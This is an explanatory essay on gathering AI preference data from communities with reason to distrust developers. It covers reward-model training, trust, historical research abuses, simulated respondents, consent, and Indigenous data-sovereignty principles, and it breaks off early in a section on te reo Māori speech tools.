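# Collecting preference data for AI alignment from communities with reason to distrust developers

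## Preference data, and why some communities distrust those who collect them

Preference data are records of which of several answers from an AI model a person judged best, or of the rules a person wants a model to follow. Developers, the companies and laboratories that train AI models, use these records late in training, after a model has learned to produce fluent text, to make its answers more helpful, less harmful or more to people's taste. The people who supply the data therefore have a small influence on how the model answers everyone else.

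Some communities, including Indigenous peoples, racial minorities and queer people, contribute almost no preference data. They also have well-documented reasons to be wary when a researcher or technology company asks them for data. A developer that wants their judgements therefore has to ask people who may be right to refuse.

### How one choice becomes training data

In an invented example, someone tells a chatbot that their grandmother treats a bad cough with a plant her family has always used, and asks whether to stop her. The model produces two answers. Answer A is that herbal remedies lack good evidence and that she should see a doctor. Answer B includes a question about which plant it is, a warning that some plants interact with blood-pressure medicine, and a list of signs that mean she needs a doctor today. An annotator, a person who compares answers for pay or as a volunteer, reads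 both and picks B. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer, the rejected one, and perhaps a rating of how strong the preference was.

One record does very little. Tens of thousands of them can train a reward model, a second model that reads a question with an answer and returns a single number, the score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook named after the method (RLHF for short), sets out the usual way of getting from choices to scores. Assume that each answer has a score, r_A and r_B, and that the chance of a person preferring A depends only on the gap between them:

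P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, uses the difference between two items' scores to predict which one a person will prefer. If the scores are equal, each item has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring item's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to about 95%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

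Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the annotators' choices. Suppose the untrained model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.5. The formula then puts the chance of someone choosing B at 38%. The annotator chose B, so the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of 0.38, about 0.97, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise B's score and lower A's. If the scores move to 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, the chance of B rises to 73% and the penalty falls to 0.31. The developer repeats this across the whole dataset, then trains the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs directly. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*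 that these methods raise nearly all the same questions about the annotators.

The standard formula has no term for who is choosing. Suppose nine in ten annotators prefer A in the grandmother's case and one in ten prefers B. The score gap that best fits those choices is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 points in A's favour. The minority's choices only make this gap somewhat narrower. A chatbot trained to get high scores is then unlikely to give answer B to anyone, including people who resemble the annotators who preferred it.

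Not every recorded choice reflects a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from cues on the screen. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

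### Written rules

The other route starts from a list of written principles, which some developers call a constitution, that a developer uses to train or judge a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, popularised the approach in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI. As Lambert describes it, a model first drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle, such as whether it encourages violence, and rewrites it. The developer trains on the rewritten answers. A model then does the annotator's job of comparing two answers and picking the one that better fits a principle from the list, and the developer uses these choices to train a reward model in the usual way. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, and has trained some of its models to consult written policies of this kind directly.

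Price is a large part of the appeal of model-generated preference data. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a model costs less than a cent. But Lambert also reports that leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

A community could supply rules instead of comparisons. A rule such as "Ask about a traditional remedy before dismissing it" applies to many conversations, whereas teaching the same lesson through comparisons would take many pairs. But a model decides what the rule means in each case, and somebody at the developer decides whether to include it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, make this complaint about Constitutional AI in general. They trace Anthropic's original list to sources such as the UN's declaration of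 human rights, which are based on individual rights, and doubt that the list represents other ethical traditions.

### Who answers, and who is missing

Most preference data comes from contractors. Developers buy comparisons from vendors who recruit and manage annotators, and who now look for credentials when the subject is difficult. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) describes start-ups that contract with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. Anthropic lists crowd workers and users among the sources of its training data, and a clause from its Claude Opus 4.8 documentation, reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, mentions workers on outside platforms who do "preference selection". Anthropic also trains on feedback that users submit and on conversations they have agreed to share. ChatGPT sometimes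 shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) presumes that these choices go into later reward models.

Developers rarely publish who their annotators are, so the best figures come from open datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures for a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, but 85% of those who worked on the general-purpose questions were in the United States, Britain or Canada. The only African countries listed were South Africa, with 0.1%, and Egypt, with less than 0.05%. The non-English part of the dataset drew on a wider pool of annotators and covered 13 languages, all widely spoken.

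Quality control then removes some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements on each pair, kept the three that agreed most with one another, and discarded the pair if even those three were too far apart. If three annotators find the first answer better, while two others from a different background find the second much better, this method drops the two judgements. That is sensible for computer code, but on a question of manners or faith it can exclude the views of the people whom broader recruitment brought in.

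Online panels and volunteer projects also have gaps. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compares raters across eight datasets, including PRISM, an academic dataset whose makers deliberately recruited widely through the panel company Prolific. Of the 1,303 PRISM raters in the comparison, 68.5% were White, 12 people were Middle Eastern and 18 fell under "non-binary or other". Those 18 may well be no fewer than that group's share of the population, but even a proportionate sample can include too few people from a small community to learn much from. Volunteer groups can be much more skewed. According to Ziems and colleagues, 89.1% of the people who built OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced dataset with over 13,000 contributors, identified as male.

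Even developers who try to recruit a representative sample may not get one. For Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta covering five countries, the researchers gave their vendor target demographics to match, but the first wave was still skewed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper on the dataset, describes a second wave aimed at the groups the first had missed and offers balanced subsets for each country.

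*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, mostly from 2023, on American survey questions. It converted their scores for each possible reply into percentages and compared these with the replies of 60 groups of Americans. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes less well, so they did not simply favour the privileged. The groups ranked in a fairly similar order across models. A community's absence from the annotator pool is therefore a reason to check how a model treats it, though the result may be unexpected. Prompting the models to favour a given group's views did not remove the bias, so developers may still need to ask the people concerned.

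### Trust and trustworthiness

Asking people for preference data raises the question of trust, which Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his regular habits, and if he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Trust involves leaving something you care about in another's power and counting on their goodwill. A person who gives preference data to a developer is in that position, because almost everything that matters happens later and out of their sight.

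A developer's trustworthiness depends on how it behaves, whatever anyone believes about it. Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures that "more trust" is a poor goal for this reason. People need to place trust well, in those who are honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, and to withhold it from the rest. To do that, they need evidence they can assess.

Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) defines distrust as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it, so where there is no commitment, there is nothing to distrust. Coyne shows that when a developer asks a community for its judgements, it is unclear what the developer is committing itself to. Annotators may be there to extend the designers' own views, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may be supplying evidence that the designers ought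 to weigh, for instance about what their community finds offensive. Or, if they are a representative group and the developer has agreed to it, they may hold some authority, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even where it disagrees. If a community thinks it is making a decision while the developer thinks it is only collecting opinions, the community will feel betrayed even though nobody lied. A developer can easily say which role it is offering, and doing so gives people a commitment to hold it to.

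Distrust can also be useful. In *(White) Tyranny and the Democratic Value of Distrust* (2015), Meena Krishnamurthy interprets Martin Luther King Jr.'s distrust of white moderates as well founded and politically valuable. Krishnamurthy understands distrust as a confident belief that others will not act as justice requires. People who hold that belief look for ways to constrain the powerful instead of waiting for them to do the right thing.

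Distrust is justified when it rests on evidence about how the collector, or institutions like it, has acted or is in a position to act. A start-up with no history can still resemble companies that have acted badly, and a firm with a clean record may have a strong incentive to reuse the data next year. Justified distrust can also be mistaken in a particular case, because an honest developer may look the same from outside as a dishonest one.

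"Building trust" is the wrong aim for a collector that has not become more trustworthy. A developer might hire a respected local figure, print leaflets in the community's language and double its sign-ups, while its contract still lets it use the answers for anything it likes. People would trust the developer more, but those who signed up would be less protected than when they were suspicious. Baier's test for such cases is whether the relationship would survive if each side knew what the other was counting on. This relationship would fail the test if the developer is counting on nobody reading the reuse clause.

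Trustworthy collectors still need outreach, because otherwise nobody will learn that they deserve trust. Distrust can also harm a community if it ends up with a model that serves it badly. A developer should therefore first make commitments that someone else can enforce, and then show people the evidence. Those commitments are worth making even if some people still decline to take part.

### Deception and harm: the Tuskegee syphilis study

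From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed 399 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed untreated. *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005), a synopsis in the journal *PLoS Medicine*, reports that doctors offered the men free medical care and lied to them that they were being treated for "bad blood". The doctors had no intention of curing them and withheld penicillin when it became available. The synopsis also reports that by the time press exposure and public outcry ended the study, 28 men had died directly of syphilis, 100 had related complications, 40 of their wives had caught the disease, and 19 of their children had been born with it. The men already had syphilis when the study began, although many people believe the doctors infected them.

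At Tuskegee, respectable-looking government doctors lied, and it took outsiders to stop them. A community that remembers this has good reason to discount a developer's own ethics statement and to ask who else can inspect how it collects preference data. Comparing two chatbot answers carries very little of the physical danger of a medical trial, and Tuskegee is no evidence that any AI developer has deceived its annotators. But the study's history can justify distrust today, whether or not that distrust makes people less likely to take part.

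### Use beyond the agreement: the Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon in Arizona and have high rates of diabetes. Starting in 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the tribe, who understood that the work was about diabetes. The consent form was broader and covered research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origin in the canyon. The tribe found out in 2003, when a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a doctoral presentation at the university. After years of litigation, the university's governing board settled in 2010. It paid $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and returned the blood, as Amy Harmon reported that year in *The New York Times*.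 Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the form had permitted the later studies, and the geneticist who led the work maintained that she had done nothing wrong.

Of the three cases, this one is the closest to preference data. Comparisons that a developer gathers to make a chatbot more tactful can also train a content filter, or a system that learns which arguments a community finds persuasive. Consent for preference data is usually broad. Wang and colleagues state that their annotators consented to the use of their data for model training, and they released the dataset under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, including commercial users. This isn't underhand, and open data benefits research, but "model training" is about as broad a phrase as "behavioral/medical disorders", and a person who agrees to it cannot foresee the uses.

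The Havasupai case also shows that research on donated blood can harm a whole people, including members who never gave any. Māori have objected to companies training speech models on their language for a similar reason. But blood carries information about a donor's relatives that a choice between two answers does not. The tribe objected that nobody had come back to ask before reusing the blood, so the case is not an argument against all reuse.

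### Exposure to hostile use: inferring sexual orientation

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, then both at Stanford University, published *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation from Facial Images*. They collected photographs of white men and women from a US dating site, where profiles showed which sex a person was looking for, ran the faces through an existing face-recognition network, and trained a simple classifier on the output. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. For women, the classifier was right 71% of the time and human judges 54%. Wang and Kosinski presented the result as a warning about privacy.

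Critics, among them Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov, argued that the classifier was largely picking up make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle. Judging which of two photographed men is gay is also much easier than finding gay men in a crowd. In the paper's own simulation of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, only 47 of the 100 men the classifier ranked as most likely to be gay were gay. Those errors may not deter a hostile police force from using such a classifier.

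Claims that AI can detect sexual orientation have given queer people reason to distrust its developers. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) cites these "gaydar" claims alongside the use of location data to target clinics that treat trans patients. It also cites interviews in which trans and non-binary users of voice assistants expressed a deep lack of trust in AI developers and discomfort at being visible to them.

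Preference data might expose people in the same way, though that study is not evidence that it would. Its photographs came from a website and nobody had volunteered them for research, so refusing to compare chatbot answers would have protected no one in it. An earlier result is more relevant. In 2013 Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed, again using pairs, that Facebook likes were enough to tell a gay man from a straight man 88% of the time. A like is a recorded preference, and a long file of someone's choices among answers about family, sex and religion might reveal as much. A thief, a buyer or a court order could also put that file in the hands of someone other than the developer, so even a well-meaning collector can't be trusted to keep it private if its security is weak.

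Demographic labels expose participants most directly. Sheppard and colleagues note that a person who enters a gender other than man or woman on a form comes out to whoever holds it. A developer can avoid creating that record by not asking about gender, but then it cannot tell whether non-binary people are missing from its data.

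## Deciding whether to collect, and whose consent is needed

A developer that wants a wary community's judgements should first name the model behaviour it hopes to change. "Serve Navajo users better" is too vague to test, but the developer can use a few hundred test questions to check whether the model asks which plant it is before advising against a traditional remedy. If the model already does this, the developer doesn't need to collect data on it. Elle's surprising results with reward models are a reason to run that check before recruiting anyone.

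A community may need affordable internet access, fonts for its script and tools for typing it more than it needs the latest chatbot, as Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*. Several of them work at Google, so the concern comes partly from inside the industry. A developer could find out whether anyone wants the change it has in mind through a few paid conversations with people who use the model and people who don't.

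Even a change that people want may do them little good. *Provocation* (Dalal, Hall and Johnson, 2024) describes an invented Vietnamese activist, Thuy, who labels photographs so that a company's image generator will depict her culture accurately. The company pays her once, then puts the improved model behind a paywall, so she has to pay to use it. Publishers that can now generate accurate pictures may stop paying Vietnamese people for advice, and a generator that depicts a community well is also better at faking images of it. The scenario is speculative and concerns pictures, but preference data has similar risks. For example, a chatbot that has learned to sound right to a community's elders could write more convincing scam messages to them. The developer should be able to say who receives each benefit, what has to happen before they receive it, and what would prevent each hostile use.

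The material may also already exist. Health services publish advice on traditional medicine, and queer organisations publish guides to respectful language. A developer could turn these into written rules without asking anyone to compare answers. But people who put things online aren't always willing to have them used this way. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and describe "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had the information and the chance. One, a volunteer moderator on a platform whose content trains language models, said she could either leave a community that meant a lot to her or resign herself to the use of her data. Twelve interviews can't show how common this reluctance is, but they are a reason to ask an organisation before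 training on its guide.

### Simulated respondents

The cheapest substitute for asking community members is to have a language model answer as if it were one of them. The developer writes a persona, such as "a 62-year-old Black woman from Alabama", and can then collect any number of comparisons from the model.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on preference data. The researchers brought back 530 people who had contributed to PRISM two years earlier and had them talk to four anonymised models and rank them. They also simulated a twin of each person by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the person's demographic details, values and description of how an AI should behave. When a twin was shown the person's own four conversations, it picked the same favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People weren't fully consistent either, and the model they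 rated highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Treating that as a realistic maximum, the twins got about a third of the way there from guessing. When the twins held their own conversations with the models, they picked the person's favourite only 32.3% of the time.

Across all participants, the twins' rankings still came close to the human ranking of the four models, because individual errors largely cancel out in a big average. This helps a developer learn which model most people like, but the developer can learn how a small community differs from most people only if the errors also cancel out within that community.

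There is evidence that telling a model to answer as a member of a demographic group can make its ratings match that group's less closely. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on texts that annotators of known race, gender, age and education had rated for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. For each text, it measured how far a model's probabilities for the five points on the scale would have to shift to match the spread of a group's ratings, such as those of Black annotators. It then repeated the measurement after telling the model to answer as a member of that group. The gap grew in instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. For offensiveness, the increase was equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one point further from the real ratings.

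The personas made these models exaggerate differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the Black persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as everyone else did, yet the female persona raised the ratings by 0.039. Personas moved the ratings of models without the extra training closer to those of every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect the training is the cause. Larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, were no easier to steer. The study covered only ratings of single English texts, and comparisons of two answers might give different results.

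Adding more information about each person helps only a little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans from their answers to over 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.20, against 0.145 for personas built from demographic details alone. On average, the twins' answers were not significantly closer to people's real answers than the personas' were. The twins estimated the whole group's average answer about as accurately as a survey of ten people, which is cheap to run. An earlier team that built twins from two-hour interviews reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure just by giving the answers that nearly everybody gives.

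Distrust may be especially hard to simulate. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 digital twins' answers to a ten-item questionnaire on distrust of the health care system with those of 400 Philadelphia jurors from a 2004 study. The twins' answers varied less on every item and showed less distrust on six of the ten. The two groups come from different samples two decades apart, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in attitudes.

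Simulations also do badly on small groups. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer World Values Survey questions as particular Americans. Adding eight demographic details did not consistently improve the results, and the largest changes tended to be in the smallest groups, where the estimates are also the noisiest. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports the most hopeful result. Its simulations improved substantially when personas accurately matched the target group, and personas that drew on earlier answers to the same survey got better as the number of answers grew, though someone must first collect those answers from people.

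Newer models may imitate people better than the ones in these tests. But a developer can only find out whether a simulation works for a community by comparing it with that community's real answers, so for now simulation is best kept to tasks such as spotting confusing questions before a pilot. People also seem to prefer being asked directly. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found various ways of personalising a model, methods that use people's explicit judgements averaged 74 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history averaged 52.5. Simulating members of a community that has already refused also ignores that refusal.

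### The right to refuse

The strongest formal support for a community's refusal is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 31 recognises the right of Indigenous peoples to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and technologies. Other articles require states to seek "free, prior and informed consent" for various measures, meaning consent given without pressure, before the measure begins, and with the facts available. The Declaration is not a binding treaty, is addressed mainly to states, and does not mention training data. Smart and colleagues infer from it that Indigenous peoples should be involved in any language data project that affects them, and want developers to respect communities that would rather not share data at all. This inference is strong for preference comparisons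 that draw on traditional knowledge, such as plant remedies, but weak for those that don't, such as a Navajo programmer's comparison of two pieces of code.

The moral case extends to communities that the Declaration doesn't cover. A model trained on some members' judgements will answer questions from and about all members, including those who weren't consulted. Being able to refuse also gives a community bargaining power, since a developer has little reason to improve its terms for people who can't say no. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Queer In AI*, go further and question whether marginalised communities should design anything with makers of harmful AI systems who put profit before those communities' safety.

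The people who refuse may not be the ones harmed by the refusal. If a council of elders turns a developer away, the teenagers in the community will go on using the chatbot, with all its mistakes. Missing data also makes it hard to prove that a model serves people badly. Sheppard and colleagues describe a test of speech recognition models on speakers who had listed their gender as male, female or other. Some models worked best for men and some for women, but none worked best for the third group. The testers could draw no firm conclusions because there were only 8 to 86 speakers in that group per language.

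One reply is that taking part might not help the teenagers either, for the reasons in Thuy's case, although Dalal and colleagues still think marginalised communities should be involved in AI development. A better reply is that a developer can fix many faults without a community's preference data, by acting on complaints, following published advice, or training the model to admit when it doesn't know. The developer, not the people who turned down its request for help, is also responsible for the answers its model gives. Many refusals are also objections to the terms. The Navajo Nation has had a moratorium on genetic research since 2002, and by 2017 its officials were discussing a policy of their own that might end it.

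Even so, refusal may leave patients worse off if only speakers of a language can tell that a model's medical advice in it is dangerous. A body considering refusal should hear from the members who use the model most, and it can set a date to reconsider. The developer should accept a refusal and fix what it can without the data, rather than send a new recruiter every few months.

### Who can consent for a community

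Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel argued in *Science* in 2000 that a community can consent to medical research only if it has a legitimate political authority. Researchers can consult other communities, but nobody in them is entitled to consent for everyone. The same distinction applies to collecting preference data.

The Navajo Nation, whose territory covers parts of Arizona, New Mexico and Utah, clearly has such an authority. It has run its own Human Research Review Board since 1996, and its Human Research Code requires anyone who wants to study people there to get the board's permission. Researchers first look for local partners and obtain written support from the places the study will affect. This usually includes resolutions from the relevant chapters (the Nation's units of local government, of which there are 110). They then submit their plans and consent forms and present the project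 to the board. After approval, researchers report on their progress and send articles to the board for approval before publishing them. At the end, they return the data to the Nation and explain the findings to the communities that took part. A developer should allow many months for all this.

The board deals mostly with health research, and a developer might argue that paying annotators is not research at all. The developer would be wiser to ask the board than to decide this alone. The Nation's jurisdiction is also limited to its territory, and many of its roughly 400,000 citizens live elsewhere, so a vendor could probably recruit Navajo annotators in Phoenix without breaking the code. But if the developer means to present the results as the views of Navajo people, it should ask the Nation wherever the annotators live. Many smaller tribes have no review board, so a developer should start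 with the tribal council.

Other communities have organisations but no government of their own. Hausa speakers live in both Nigeria and Niger because, as Smart and colleagues point out, colonial powers drew the border without regard to language or culture. Neither state can consent for all of them, nor can any broadcaster, mosque or writers' association. An organisation can agree to the use of what belongs to it, such as its name, archive or premises. A developer should therefore approach several organisations, publish which ones agreed and to what, and avoid describing their agreement as the community's consent.

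A partner organisation can still help a lot by checking findings and raising objections. Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi (2026), in *Towards Designing for Resilience*, introduced BizChat, an AI tool for writing business plans, through workshops at a feminist makerspace in Pittsburgh. One of them had belonged to the makerspace for years, and they took their findings back to it for correction. They had advertised the workshops as business planning and left AI out of the title so as not to scare people off. A community partner raised concerns about transparency that an outside recruiter might never have heard.

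Even a good partner can't represent everyone in a dispersed community such as queer people. Queer in AI, a volunteer network with about 870 members in more than 47 countries, began with a president and officers but replaced them with an open structure that any member can help run. Ovalle and colleagues call choosing any person or group to represent all queer people "reductive and impossible". Prominent organisers also attract harassment, so a developer that insists on a named representative may expose that person to it.

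Sheppard and colleagues propose a way to proceed without a representative, designed for queer speech data. The first step is to ask whom the project will serve, counting anyone who identifies as queer. The second is to ask who might be left out. Recruiting through Queer in AI, for example, would reach mainly English speakers from richer countries. Wider outreach would help, but somebody will always be missing, and the project should state who. Next, the members work out the project's goals. They may then need to reconsider whom the project serves, because choosing a language also changes who the community is. Along the way, they decide which matters need group consensus and which each person can settle alone. For preference data, the group might agree on topics and permitted uses, while each person decides whether to take part, how to be credited and whether to withdraw.

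A community can reach consensus without a public meeting. A project on AI in mental health, which Sheppard and colleagues also describe, plans to consult queer people through several rounds of anonymous surveys, a method that would suit people who aren't out. A community also may not want maximum secrecy. Researchers who work with speech from people with neurological disorders have called for strict security, but members of StammerTalk, a community project that recorded people who stutter, argued for releasing their data publicly.

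### When consents conflict

A community member who declines to join a project doesn't take part, even if the community's government has agreed to it. It is hard to make that choice free in a small place where leaders may notice who stays away. The developer should never tell the leaders who signed up, and any payment to the community should not depend on the number of participants.

The decision is harder when a community's representative body refuses but a member wants to take part. In 2010, geneticists published genome data from four San men in Namibia, who had given their consent on video. San leaders asked why nobody had approached them first, and the geneticists answered that ethics committees in three countries had approved the work. In 2017, San leaders in South Africa launched a research code they had written themselves, which requires researchers to go through the San Council.

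Preference data isn't linked to a person's relatives the way a genome is, so a community body that refuses a project has only a weak claim to stop a member from working as an ordinary annotator, as people from many communities already do. The UN Declaration protects Indigenous people as individuals as well as collectively. The body's claim is much stronger if the developer recruits people because they belong to the community, asks about restricted matters such as ceremonies, or presents the results as the community's view. It is usually fairest to drop the community project but let the person work on general questions in the general annotator pool.

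Two bodies that each claim to speak for a community may also disagree about whether to consent. Most of the elected councils of the Wet'suwet'en, a people in British Columbia, signed agreements with the company behind the Coastal GasLink pipeline, while hereditary chiefs who claim authority over the wider territory opposed it. Construction went ahead, and in 2020 the dispute led to police raids and to rail blockades across Canada. The stakes with preference data are far lower, but a developer will face the same temptation to treat whichever body agrees as the legitimate one. It should ask both bodies which of them decides about the project's subject, such as language or religion, and wait if they can't settle it. Sometimes the developer can run a smaller project, named for the one town or dialect it covers, if that group's own leaders agree.

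Even a government whose authority is undisputed can fail some of its people. In 2007, voters in the Cherokee Nation amended its constitution to exclude most descendants of people whom Cherokees had enslaved, and a federal court did not confirm the descendants' right to citizenship until 2017. If the Nation had agreed to a data project in those years, its agreement could hardly have counted as consent from those descendants. Similarly, a religious council might approve a project on family life whose results its queer members would dispute.

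Under Canada's national policy on research ethics, researchers who work with Indigenous communities should consider people who may have no voice in the formal leadership. A developer can do this by offering a private way to take part that doesn't go through the leaders, and by telling the leaders about it from the start. If the leaders refuse to allow this, the developer shouldn't claim that the data represents the whole community.

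### What a consent form should say

Ajmani's interviews show how consent can fail even when people have signed a form. Katie, who labelled data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said most workers skip long consent documents because "time is money". She only began to wonder what her work was for when she had to tag photographs of border crossings. Fiona, a content moderator, saw samples before agreeing to the work, but the job turned out to be watching gruesome videos from the war in her home country. Of the three, only Falen, who annotates therapy sessions for a mental health company, could keep deciding after she had signed, because she can turn down a session she finds too hard and get another.

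A form for preference data should therefore be short, with details available to those who want them. It should state:

- who is asking, who is paying, and who outside the company will receive the answers;
- what the person will read, including the worst of it, and that they can skip any item without losing pay;
- which models the answers will train and for what purpose, which uses the developer rules out, and that it will ask again before any new use;
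- whether the developer is bound by the answers or will only take them into account;
- what the developer will store alongside each answer, for how long, and who can connect it to a name;
- how to withdraw, what withdrawal can still achieve once training has begun, and whether the data will become public;
- which community body has agreed, if any, and that the person can decline without that body finding out;
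- what the person will receive, and that the developer can't promise a better model;
- that refusing costs nothing, and whom to contact outside the company if something goes wrong.

The promise that people can refuse without penalty is the easiest to break, because a developer can offer something people need and require their data in return. Romero Lauro and colleagues avoided this by separating use of BizChat from consent to their research. A screen let people opt in, opt out, or learn more. People who opted out could still use the whole tool and attend the workshops, and anyone could change their mind later. The researchers also disclosed who they were, who would see the data, and where and for how long they would keep it.

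The 48 people who used BizChat had come through workshops or word of mouth and wanted the tool, yet 18 of them, more than a third, opted out of sharing their data. If the researchers had made consent a condition of access, some of the 18 might have agreed reluctantly. A developer collecting preference data could likewise give a community free access to the model, or a workshop on using it safely, whether or not anyone agrees to compare answers.

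## Who owns and controls the data afterwards

The developer normally keeps the records of people's choices and decides which models to train on them, who else gets a copy and when to delete them. Communities that claim data sovereignty, the right to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them or from them, want to make those decisions themselves. Indigenous peoples have done most of the work of turning this idea into rules and contracts. They had health records, speech and text in mind, so some clauses fit preference data badly.

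### Principles of data sovereignty

In Canada, First Nations use four principles known as OCAP. A committee behind a national health survey started with three of them in 1998 and soon added possession. *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, from the First Nations Information Governance Centre, defines them roughly like this:

- **Ownership:** a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns their personal information.
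- **Control:** the community can direct every stage of a project, including the planning and the management of the results.
- **Access:** the community can get data about itself wherever it is held, and decides who else can.
- **Possession:** the community, or a steward acting for it, has physical control of the data.

Possession does the most to protect the other three OCAP principles, because a First Nation that runs the server doesn't have to ask a company to honour its wishes. For preference data, OCAP would mean agreeing the questions with the Nation, giving it a complete copy of the answers, or ideally the master copy, and letting it decide who else receives one. The principles are meant only for First Nations, and each Nation interprets them for itself. The Centre trademarked the name after finding that researchers were misrepresenting it, so a developer shouldn't advertise a project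 with Māori or queer annotators as following OCAP.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. An international network, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, published them in 2019 to complement FAIR, a set of guidelines for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE addresses the people the data describes and what the data is for. The network's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) calls CARE a minimum standard and gives priority to a people's own rules where it has them. It also applies CARE to existing data, so a developer that adopts CARE has to find out what Indigenous data it already holds, including old annotation files.

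CARE is deliberately general. The summary published by ELOKA, an Arctic data and knowledge programme, lists "for equitable outcomes" under collective benefit, which doesn't specify how much a developer should pay or whom.

Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, published six principles in 2018: rangatiratanga (authority), whakapapa (relationships), whanaungatanga (obligations), kotahitanga (collective benefit), manaakitanga (reciprocity) and kaitiakitanga (guardianship). Under the authority principle, organisations should store Māori data in New Zealand whenever possible. Under the relationships principle, they should record where data came from, why it was collected and who was involved. Guardianship includes the right of Māori to decide which data is open and which is restricted.

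New Zealand is a good place for Indigenous communities to claim authority over their data. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over their taonga, or treasures, and that many Māori now count data among them. But the country has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. The First Nations Information Governance Centre complains more broadly that no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information. So in practice, data sovereignty principles bind a company only if it adopts them or signs a contract that includes them.

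### Whisper and te reo Māori

Te Hiku Media is a charity that tribes in the far north of New Zealand set up more than 30 years ago to revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. Large technology companies showed little interest in the language, so Te Hiku built its own tools. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists speech recognition, speech synthesis and instant pronunciation feedback among these tools, and also lists $15 million in funding.

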